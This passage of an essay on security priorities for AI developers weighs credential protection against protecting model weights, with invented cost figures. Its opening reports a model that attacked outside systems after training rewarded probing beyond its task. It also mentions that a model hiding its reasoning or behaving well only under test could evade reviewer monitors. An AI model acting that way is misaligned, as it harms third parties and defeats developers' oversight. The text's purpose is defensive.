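Some defences work only on models. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, which they can't do with an employee, and decide what its training rewards. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model behind most of the July attack for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing became more common over one training run. While cutting a human thief's reward means making the goods worth less, cutting a model's reward can mean making sure that a stolen answer never earns a good score.

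Instructions and monitoring can help too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it gives its commercial coding agents cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. But OpenAI measured both effects on an attack it had already studied. A model that hid its reasoning, or behaved well only when it suspected a test, would be harder to stop this way. Network limits and spending caps don't depend on the model's honesty, so a developer needs both kinds of defence.

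### Most stolen or worst loss?

A company can start by protecting what thieves take most often, which is API keys and computing credits. Those losses are certain, the fixes are fairly cheap, and the company can see within months whether thefts have fallen. Or it can start with the worst possible loss. For a leading developer, that is probably its best model's weights, since nobody can disable a stolen copy.

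Both approaches make credentials a priority. Experts in the RAND study of research secrets judged that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could exploit exposed credentials. A state trying to steal weights may start with the same kind of leaked password that a reseller would use to run up a bill.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this agreement goes. The company from the earlier example loses $20 million a year to key thefts, and its 1 percent yearly risk of losing the weights has an expected cost of $100 million. Suppose better credentials would cost $3 million a year, halve the key thefts and remove a fifth of the risk to the weights. They would save an expected $30 million a year, or $10 for every dollar spent. Suppose adding encrypted computation and hardware limits after that would cost $30 million a year and halve the remaining risk to the weights. They would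 save an expected $40 million a year, or about $1.33 per dollar.

If the yearly risk to the weights were only 0.1 percent, better credentials would still save $12 million, four times their cost. The second programme would save only $4 million and cost $30 million. Better credentials should therefore come first whether the risk is high or low, while the second programme is worth its cost only if the risk is high enough.

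The two approaches still differ on which credentials to fix first. A company worried about frequent thefts would begin with customers' keys in public code, while one worried about the worst loss would begin with administrator accounts, signing keys and anything else that leads to the weights. The second starting point is better for a leading developer because those credentials are far fewer and can also be used to create ordinary keys. Spending caps for customers can follow quickly, since different staff can usually do that work. A company that only uses other developers' models has no weights of its own to lose and can start with caps and short-lived keys.

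After securing credentials, a leading developer should reduce the number of copies of its weights, require two people to approve any new copy, and plant decoys. These steps need little new technology. Next, it should separate its most valuable research secrets, beginning with the projects that would help a rival most. Protecting bulk training text can wait, because most of it is public.

Encrypted computation, hardware limits and isolated data centres come later in this order because of their cost, but developers have to plan for them earlier. RAND advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next, except for measures that take so long that companies have to start them early. Some SL5 measures could take years. If a developer expects to have a model within three years that a hostile state would make a top-priority target, it has to start designing the isolated data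 centre now.

That expense may not make financial sense for the developer, since much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on other people. Customers who receive large bills have a reason to demand spending caps, but the public can't easily demand better protection for weights it will never see. Governments therefore have the stronger reason to set a minimum level of protection for weights, and a rule that covered every leading developer would also leave thieves fewer poorly protected targets.
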